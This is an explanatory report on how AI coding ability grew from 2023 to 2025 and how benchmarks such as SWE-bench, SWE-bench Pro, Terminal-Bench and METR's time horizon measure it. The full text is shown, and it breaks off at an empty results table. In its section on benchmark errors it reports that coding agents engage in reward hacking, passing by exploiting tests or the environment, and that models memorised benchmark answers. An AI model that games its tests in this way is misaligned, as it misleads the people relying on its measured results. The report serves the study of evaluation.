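# AI capability growth from 2023 to 2025 and the rise of autonomous coding: the claims and how they are measured

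## What is claimed about AI coding between 2023 and 2025

Large language models are programs that produce text, including computer code, in response to written requests. In 2023, a programmer using one typically asked for a short piece of code and copied the answer into a file by hand. By the end of 2025, some programmers were giving a model a whole task, such as fixing a bug in a program of many thousand lines, and reviewing the work once the model had finished. A common account is that this change happened because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date, improved so fast that they can now write software largely on their own.

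The companies that build the models make the strongest claims about AI coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which Nolan (2026) credits to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the recent past into three stages: chatbots from 2023 to 2025, then agents that write and edit code, and "today" agents that run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff added to the company's code base in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

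The reported share of code written by AI depends heavily on whose code is counted. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote all of Boris Cherny's code at Anthropic, while a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive had put his company's share at about 30%. These figures also measure only authorship, so a line Claude wrote to an engineer's exact instructions counts the same as a line from a task that nobody watched.

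Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) make a more guarded claim in the October update of the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review advised by a panel with members from 30 countries. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 general-purpose systems went from simple assistants to more autonomous agents that can plan, write, test and repair code, but only in "relatively simple software projects under idealised conditions". They add that success rates on realistic workplace tasks remained low.

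*The massive change in how software is produced*, by the Australian research body Gradient Institute, makes a similar claim but puts the turning point later. It says developers found in November 2025, after the release of the model Claude Opus 4.5, that Anthropic's coding tool could build software fit for real use "fairly reliably, semi-autonomously". The institute treats the companies' own figures only as a sign of the direction of change, because the companies have an obvious interest in the claims.

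*Defining AI Agents* (September 2026), a survey of definitions and measures, contradicts the claims above, stating that fully autonomous agents "are not yet in operation". The survey is more recent than those claims, so readers can't dismiss it as a judgement on older models. Much of the disagreement, though, depends on how "autonomous" is defined.

### A trend, a level and a cause

The popular account runs together three claims that need different evidence:

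- Capability grew quickly. This is a trend.
- Models can code autonomously. This is a level.
- The growth in capability made the autonomy possible. This is a cause.

To check the trend, researchers have to measure models from different years the same way, on a scale where equal distances have a consistent meaning. To check the level, they need only one model, tasks that resemble real work, and a record of how much help people gave along the way. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a model can improve tenfold from a very low base and still be useless without a supervisor.

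The claim about cause is the hardest to establish, and proponents tend to assert it in passing. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team*, a guide for managers, says that models can now sustain longer chains of reasoning, which potentially brings the whole software development cycle within their reach. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of 2025 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes an immediate boost in coding ability to reasoning models, meaning models trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. Both infer the cause from timing and a plausible mechanism.

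Anthropic writes that the amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. But a model can run code only if someone has built a tool that executes its commands. Better models may have made such a tool worth building, but it was still a separate change, so the timing doesn't clearly show which of the two caused the rise. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports that redesigning the commands a model could use markedly increased the number of tasks it solved, with no change to the model itself.

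Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) raise an objection of principle in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Developers can make a strong model ask its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple jobs. If that is right, growing capability can make autonomy sensible, but a person still has to grant it.

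### How a coding agent works through a bug report

A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, edit code, run it and react to the results. The model by itself only produces text. The software that gives it tools, memory and instructions is the scaffold, which some writers call a harness. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the model as doing the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes the commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

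Scaffolds differ a good deal. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a general command line, and Agentless, which replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and validating the repair.

Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent and analysed its runs on 2,294 tasks from popular Python projects. The scaffold starts by giving the model the bug report, instructions and a list of available commands. The model replies with a short note on what to do next and one command. The scaffold executes the command and sends back the result, and this exchange repeats until the run ends.

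The agent usually starts by trying to reproduce the bug. It writes a short script that should trigger the bug and runs it; 156 of the 286 successful runs with the model GPT-4 Turbo began this way. It then searches from a keyword in the bug report to a directory, then a file, then particular lines, reading at most 100 lines at a time.

An edit can be very small. In one case, the agent was editing a 3,093-line equation-solving file, and the model generated a note that the code needed to check that all powers were the same. Its command replaced lines 404 to 407 with a version that included this check. The scaffold checks the syntax of every edit, discards invalid ones and prompts the model to try again.

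Next the agent reruns its small script, or runs the project's existing tests, and often finds that the repair did not work. From about the fifth turn onwards, it mostly alternates between editing and running code, returning to the search commands when a repair in one function exposes an error in another. When the agent submits, the scaffold collects the changes for scoring. The median successful run took 12 turns.

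It was a clumsy process in 2024. In just over half of all runs, at least one edit failed the syntax check. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding at the outset, but only a 57.2% chance after a single failure. The loop has changed much less since then than the models have. OpenAI describes its Codex agent in the same terms, but adds that every turn ends with a message to the user, who then takes back control.

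### What "autonomous" covers

People use AI for coding in ways that differ mainly in who runs the code and who notices when it fails.

| Way of working | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a line | Suggests the next words or lines | Accepts or rejects each suggestion |
| Answering in a chat | Writes or explains code on request | Copies the code, runs it, reports errors back |
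| Acting under supervision | Edits files and runs commands | Watches, approves risky steps, corrects the course |
| Working unattended | Takes a task from request to finished change | Sets the task and reviews the result |

"Autonomous" commonly means working unattended, but writers often also use it for acting under supervision. When Yang and colleagues write of agents that solve problems autonomously, they mean that no person intervenes between the bug report and the submitted fix. The word rarely covers deciding what to build or deploying a change without review. OpenAI divides each stage of development into work that engineers delegate, review or own, and it leaves new or ambiguous problems to the engineers. Handing over a multi-step task and reviewing the result is usually called an agentic workflow.

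Feng and colleagues use a finer scale, based on the user's role. In the summary given by *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale, an operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. The agent consults an approver only when a specified risk requires approval, and an observer can only monitor. Feng and colleagues place SWE-agent and Devin, a commercial coding agent from Cognition, at the approver level.

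That is one step below the top, which largely reconciles the sceptics with the enthusiasts, because an agent can finish a job with nobody watching and still not be "fully autonomous" as *Defining AI Agents* uses the term. The table also puts an agent that runs alone for two minutes in the same row as one that runs alone for a day. This is why the research organisation METR measures a time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate.

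### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and programmers used it mainly through chat. Tools for running such models in loops came soon after. Microsoft published Autogen, a framework for coordinating several agents, late in 2023, and Devin, SWE-agent and OpenHands followed in 2024. *Agents Ascendant*, DeepLearning.AI's review of that year, calls "agentic" the field's new buzzword. Coding agents therefore predate reasoning models, though reasoning models may have made them much better.

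OpenAI released o1, the first of those models, in September 2024, and DeepSeek and Google followed with their own. According to the update by Bengio and colleagues, developers reward such a model during training for reaching correct answers, then give it more computing power to work through a problem when someone uses it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that the advance was greatest on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. Coding problems are often of this kind, because one can run the code against tests.

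In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. It is a scaffold around Claude that can search and read code, edit files, and write and run tests. Gradient Institute recounts that two more products followed in May 2025. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, introduced an agent that accepts an assignment and returns a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that a maintainer accepts or rejects. OpenAI released its Codex agent, which ran each task in an isolated environment and could work on several at once. By the end of the year, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, such products were splitting long jobs among sub-agents, typically with one to start the tasks and track progress.

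Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.5*) and called it the best model in the world for coding and agents (*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*). The same day, Willison (2025) noted in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had come out within the previous week.

New models and new tools came out in turn, sometimes months apart and sometimes together, so it is hard to tell which deserves credit. Even by its proponents' accounts, the strongest form of the claim about autonomy describes the last weeks of 2025 and the months after. Gradient Institute dates semi-autonomous work on production software to the very end of 2025. Anthropic reports a second, steeper rise in its own output in 2026, when models began to work autonomously for longer.

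### Benchmarks, saturation and contamination

Much of the evidence on the trend comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method, which allows models from different years to be compared on the same work. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real bug report and the code it concerns, then scores the repair with the project's own tests.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer show which is better, which Anthropic says happens close to 100%. After that, scores have little room to rise, so models can appear to have stopped improving when they are still getting better.

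Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Bug reports from open-source projects and their fixes are posted on public websites, so a model may have been trained on the solution before the test. This inflates the model's measured ability. It can also create a false trend of improvement, because newer models are usually trained on more recent text, which is more likely to include the answers.

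Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability even when no answers have leaked. Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over smoothly to real applications.

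## Coding benchmarks: HumanEval, SWE-bench and their successors

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, the standard test of a model's coding was HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems that OpenAI researchers had written by hand and published in July 2021. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) compares some of the problems to simple software interview questions.

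"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" shows three HumanEval problems with the success rates of Codex, an early model whose name OpenAI later reused for its coding agent. Codex wrote a correct function in 90% of attempts when the task was to add 1 to every number in a list, 17% when it was to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.5% when it was to undo a given scrambling of text.

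The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the 200 are all wrong. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of correct attempts. Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, but the second figure assumes that tests are already available to identify a correct attempt.

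HumanEval could not test autonomy because the model only has to write a single function. A person has already decided that the function is needed, named it and specified what it should return. The model has no files to search and no existing code to break, and it never runs what it writes. Chen and colleagues knew that real programming involves repeated attempts and bug fixes, and treated drawing many samples as a rough stand-in.

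### A real repository and hidden tests

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) replaced the invented exercises with work that programmers had already done. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

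For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. The average project has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, and the human fix changed about 33 lines. The model returns a patch, which is a list of lines to add or remove. The scoring software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests already passed on the old code, so a failure means the patch broke something else. A patch counts only if every test in both groups passes.

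One of the tasks, sphinx-8713, shows how a plausible repair can fail. Sphinx generates documentation from comments in Python code, and one of its settings controls how lists of parameters look. A user reported that Sphinx misformatted "Other Parameters" sections when this setting was on, and included the code that seemed to be at fault. Jimenez and colleagues gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such tasks, the report and the full text of the files that needed editing, a total of 1,558 lines.

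SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its patch formats the section as if the setting were always on, whereas the programmer's fix checks the setting first. The patch failed because one of the hidden tests builds the documentation with the setting off and checks the output. Someone who tried only the reported case would probably have thought the patch worked.

### From 2% to 14%

The best model in October 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. The projects were too long for it to read, so Jimenez and colleagues used a text-search program to pick files whose wording resembled the issue. In one configuration, for almost half of the tasks, the program picked none of the files that needed changing. Claude 2 then had to write its patch in a single reply without running anything, rather than working as an agent, and only 43% of its patches were well formed enough to apply. When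 the researchers gave it the right files, it solved 4.8%.

Cognition announced a much higher score for its agent Devin in March 2024. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin resolved 79 of 570 issues, or 13.86%. The issues were a random quarter of the full set, which gives the score a sampling error of roughly three percentage points either way. Devin could open any file, run code and revise its work for up to 45 minutes, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes. Cognition acknowledges that the earlier results are not strictly comparable.

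Much of that jump may have come from letting a model work in a loop. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the 2,294 tasks when Jimenez and colleagues tested it with a single reply per task, and 12.5% (286 tasks) when Yang and colleagues ran it inside SWE-agent.

### The Verified subset

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures in these early scores. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user points out that a setting called "copy" has no effect. The hidden test requires the repaired code to issue a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the agent never sees. Cognition found the same problem in a task from the web framework Django, where passing depended on the exact text of an error message.

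OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how vague its description was and one for how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The reviews flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3%. It then kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

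A typical remaining task concerns kernS, a function in the algebra library SymPy. According to the bug report, kernS crashes when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test checks that kernS now returns the right expression for that text, so any repair that works will pass.

Cleaning the test set doubled the score of GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold, from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on Verified. Verified is somewhat easier, since developers estimated that fewer than 10% of its tasks would take a person over an hour, compared with about 22% in the original. But average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had mostly removed impossible tasks.

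OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how much the best score on Verified changed in the six months to February 2026, but does not name the models.

| Date | System | Test set | Solved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, single reply, files found by text search | All 2,294 tasks | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
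| March 2024 | Devin, an agent with 45 minutes | Random 570 of the 2,294 | 13.86% | Cognition |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o in Agentless | Original set | 16% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o in Agentless | Verified, 500 tasks | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| About August 2025 | Best reported | Verified | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Best reported | Verified | 80.9% | OpenAI |

The best score at the end of 2025 therefore lay between 74.9% and 80.9%. The rise from 33.2% to about 80% is a fairer comparison than the forty-fold rise from 1.96% to 80.9%, because the tasks stayed the same. The forty-fold figure also includes the effects of the move to agents and of a change of test set that by itself doubled scores.

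Scaffolds varied even on SWE-bench Verified. Its official leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts and review them, so the maintainers offer a separate "Bash Only" view for comparing the models themselves. The set of tasks can also vary slightly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports scores on the 484 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own machines.

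### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require an incidental detail of the original fix. One task is to add Python's type hints to the diagrams drawn by a tool in the code checker Pylint. The tests import a helper function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct program whose helper has a different name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One SymPy fix dealt with three issues, but the task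 describes only one of them and the tests cover all three. A further 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model kept failing them. The 82 bad tasks it found make up at least 16.4% of the full 500, since it did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI puts the rate at only 5% to 10%, reasoning that maintainers had accepted every fix and three annotators had checked every task. The audit is probably the better evidence, because maintainers who accept one fix have not checked whether the tests would accept a different one.

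OpenAI also looked for contamination, which it suspected after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter called edit_only that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the set. GPT-5 was given the answers and had 15 turns to find a prompt that elicited details. Another model graded the replies and, in the worst cases, checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models had memorised at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced one task's description and complete fix from the task's identifier alone, and Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

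OpenAI concluded that rising scores on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the tasks during training, and it stopped reporting them. The transcripts prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not say how many were memorised or how many points they added. The last rise, from 74.9% to 80.9%, is the most suspect because it amounts to 30 tasks, about as many as the near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved.

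### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines. All 1,865 tasks in SWE-bench Pro need changes of at least ten lines, and the average fix changes 107 lines across four files.

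To make contamination less likely, the researchers took the public tasks from projects whose licences create legal obstacles for companies that might train on the code. They also bought private code from start-ups. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, 276 from the start-ups, and 858 that the researchers are holding back for a later check.

Deng and colleagues rewrote each description and added a list of requirements, including the names of any functions the tests expect. This prevents the Pylint problem, but an agent given this much detail hardly has to work out what the user wants, so the scores are weaker evidence of autonomy. The researchers acknowledge that they are testing the ability to carry out a repair rather than to resolve ambiguity.

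In the autumn of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.6% of the public tasks and GPT-5 solved 41.8%. On the start-ups' code, GPT-5 solved 15.7%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 17.8%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code. Models may also have seen some of the public code in training, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that frontier models' scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It does not say which model or scaffold produced the 23.3%, which is far below the 43.6% that Deng and colleagues give for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Starting from 43.6%, the gain is 37 points instead of 57.

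The same post reports an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. Agents that could run the code re-examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

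"Broken" here covers overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, which cause good work to fail. It also covers tests that check too little of the requested feature, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

A model can pass tasks that are counted as broken. A score of 80.3% is 587 passes, and by the lower count of faults only 531 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests can explain about 30 of those, based on the agents' figure of 4.1%. For most of the others, unless the auditors were too harsh, the model must have met a requirement that wasn't clearly stated, through good judgement, luck or memory. Memory is a less obvious explanation than it was for Verified,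 because OpenAI's earlier check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro.

### Terminal-Bench

All of these tests focus on changing the code of an existing project. Terminal-Bench, developed by the Laude Institute, Stanford and volunteer contributors, covers more of the work around the code. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 hand-made tasks, such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. Each task comes with an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a set of tests and a worked solution. The agent types commands into the environment, and the tests check whether it has completed the task.

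In May 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) listed Claude Opus 4 as the best model on the original core set, with 43.2%. By October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.27% on a corrected set of 89 tasks. Vals AI had by then stopped running new models on this version.

The developers had already responded with a harder version, Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 tasks in seven domains. An agent's submissions can include database snapshots, formal proofs and engineering drawings. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. The harder tasks also widened the gaps between models. Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0.

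Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight tasks, two because every current model always solved them and two because solutions had appeared in public. The developers also repaired 19 tasks and gave agents a uniform time limit of eight hours. They warn that these changes require rerunning every model, so scores on 4.0 are not comparable with scores on 3.0.

Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points, on the 66 tasks that remain. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page showed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. If their margins of error are similar, those three scores are too close to rank the models.

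### Which errors raise a score and which lower it

Strict tests, vague descriptions and limits that have little to do with coding ability all lower scores. Agents on earlier versions of Terminal-Bench sometimes ran out of time. In other cases the model or its provider refuses a task, which usually counts as a failure.

Scores are too high when the tests check too little, when the model has memorized the answer or finds it online, or when an agent passes by exploiting the tests or the environment instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) records reward hacking attempts in 13.8% of runs on its 20 very long tasks. Frontier agents solve fewer than 30% of these tasks.

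Benchmark builders now block some of these routes. Cognition deleted later versions of each project so that Devin could not look up the fix. Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs its tests in a separate environment, and its reviewers test each new task with an agent that is meant to cheat. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) delete a research paper's main contribution from its published code and ask an agent to write a replacement that beats the original on every measure. The agent has no internet access and cannot see the final tests. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, but on 16 of the 48 tasks, no agent passed.

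Faulty tests barely distort the trend in scores as long as the tasks stay the same, because a test that rejects correct solutions lowers scores in both 2024 and 2026. But faulty tests also limit how high scores can go. If all 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a curve that flattens near 80% might reflect that limit rather than slower progress by the models.

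Contamination is more dangerous because it can grow over time. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2 did about as well on issues from 2023 (4.23%) as on older ones (4.87%), so memorisation seems to have helped it little. It evidently helped the models of 2025 and 2026 more. If GPT-4o passed none of the 82 faulty tasks and the best model of early 2026 passed them all from memory, those tasks would account for 16.4 of the 47.7 points gained on Verified. Memorised answers to sound tasks could account for more, but OpenAI's audit does not quantify them.

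The start-ups' code in SWE-bench Pro gives a cleaner comparison, because models are unlikely to have trained on code that was never public. Deng and colleagues ran every model with the same scaffold and 50-turn limit. GPT-4o solved about 10 of the 276 tasks (3.6%) and GPT-5 solved about 43 (15.7%). The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is therefore real, even if the public scores exaggerate its size.

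The level is much harder to determine. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of Pro's public tasks in the same tests, and neither figure is the "true" one, since each depends on whose code the model has to repair. A maintainer might also reject a patch that passes. Jimenez and colleagues found that model-written code could pass its tests and still be less efficient or harder to read than a person's.

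## How METR's time horizon is computed

A score of 43.6% on SWE-bench Pro can't be converted into a score on HumanEval. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so it can rank only the models of a year or two. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would presumably have failed every task in SWE-bench, since Claude 2 solved only 2% of them four years later. Any test easy enough for GPT-2 would be trivial for the models of 2025. A chart that includes both GPT-2 and the 2025 models needs tasks of very different difficulty and a common unit for comparing them.

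METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) run a model on a set of tasks measured this way and estimate the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. This length is the model's 50% time horizon.

Measuring tasks by human time also avoids a bias that METR sees in many benchmarks, whose makers pick tasks because current models fail them. For example, the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, an exam-style benchmark, removed questions that the best models of the day could answer. This makes those models look worse compared with people than they would on ordinary questions.

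Task length can be expected to matter because, as METR observes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its March announcement of the method, agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. The data fit this reasonably well. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the average success rate of all their models against the logarithm of the time the tasks took humans, a straight line accounted for about 80% of the variation.

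### The 170 tasks

The original suite combines three sets of tasks:

- 97 tasks come from HCAST, a varied collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours.
- 7 come from RE-Bench, which consists of difficult research problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours.
- 66 belong to a new set, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), whose single-step tasks take between one and 30 seconds.

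Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing longer. Their paper gives examples from across the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four file names is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
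| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

According to METR, a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common software package, while tasks that someone might pay for separately start at around an hour.

### Timing people

METR collected more than 800 attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They knew the field but not the particular task or its code, so their times are closer to those of a capable newcomer than to those of someone who maintains the program.

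People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, compared with 236 of 249 attempts at the short SWAA tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts only. If two people finish in 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic scale, on which 60 is halfway between 30 and 120.

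Leaving out failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Not all of the task times were measured. Researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks. The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed rating of eight hours because people work on them for a set period and try to get the best score they can.

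### Running the models

Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models released between 2019 and 2025, 12 of which they count as frontier models for their time. They put each model in a scaffold and ran it about eight times on every task, for roughly 1,360 runs per model. Repeated runs matter because a model can solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt.

Every run counts as either a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a score on a continuous scale, so the researchers set a pass mark for them that represents human performance. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target score that the human participants were also trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

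Some tasks are variants of one another, and a model that can do one can often do the others. To keep a large family of similar tasks from dominating the result, Kwa and colleagues divide each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of four then counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

### The curve and its 50% point

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from human time. Write p for that chance and t for the human time of the task. The curve is

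$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks of a given length has odds of 4 to 1 at that length. Each time t doubles, the right side falls by b, so b measures how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer, while a sets the overall level. Logistic regression fits a separate curve to each model by finding the a and b that best match that model's recorded successes and failures.

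At a success rate of 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. Setting the left-hand side to 0 gives the 50% horizon:

$$t_{50} = 2^{a/b}$$

At 80% the left-hand side is log 4, or about 1.386. Solving for t again gives

$$t_{80} = 2^{(a-1.386)/b} = t_{50}\cdot 2^{-1.386/b}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore always shorter than the 50% horizon, by a factor that depends only on b. Kwa and colleagues write the same equation in terms of the 50% horizon, replacing a with b times the logarithm of that horizon.

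Suppose a model has b = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings below 60 minutes. Since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, that is about 12 minutes. The same curve gives the model a 65% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 35% for a two-hour task and 14% for an eight-hour task. It also predicts that the model will fail about 3% of one-minute tasks.

A value of 0.6 for b is typical of the models in the original paper. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between about 0.54 and 0.69.

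Newer models can have flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizons on the original suite as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio of nearly 11 implies a b of about 0.4. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so someone who needs a model to succeed four times out of five would have seen little of the gain in the 50% horizon.

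Kwa and colleagues took the idea from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test takers' ability and test items' difficulty together. Usually, an item counts as difficult if test takers tend to get it wrong. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes humans, so it can express a model's ability in minutes.

The method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that this holds poorly for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty for models hardly rises with task length.

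### Neither a running time nor a limit

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that the model can work for two hours. In the equation, t is the time a person needs, and the model's running time does not appear. The horizon would be the same whether the model finished a two-hour task in ten minutes or spent all night on it.

By definition, a model with a two-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, even within METR's suite. It fails more often on some of these tasks than on others, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models. A 50% success rate could mean that the model solves every such task on half of its attempts, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never the rest. The horizon is the same in both cases, but a user who knew which tasks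 the second model could solve would find it far more dependable.

A model can also complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues put o3's at 110 minutes, yet o3 succeeded at several tasks that take people more than four hours.

### Results from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2026, METR released new estimates called Time Horizon 1.1, or TH1.1 (METR, 2026). It added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15, which brought the suite to 228. It also revised 53 tasks, changing the description, the human time or both. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that a model could pass by cheating. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had a small effect on the results.

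| Model | 50% horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Interval (minutes) | Earlier estimate on 170 tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
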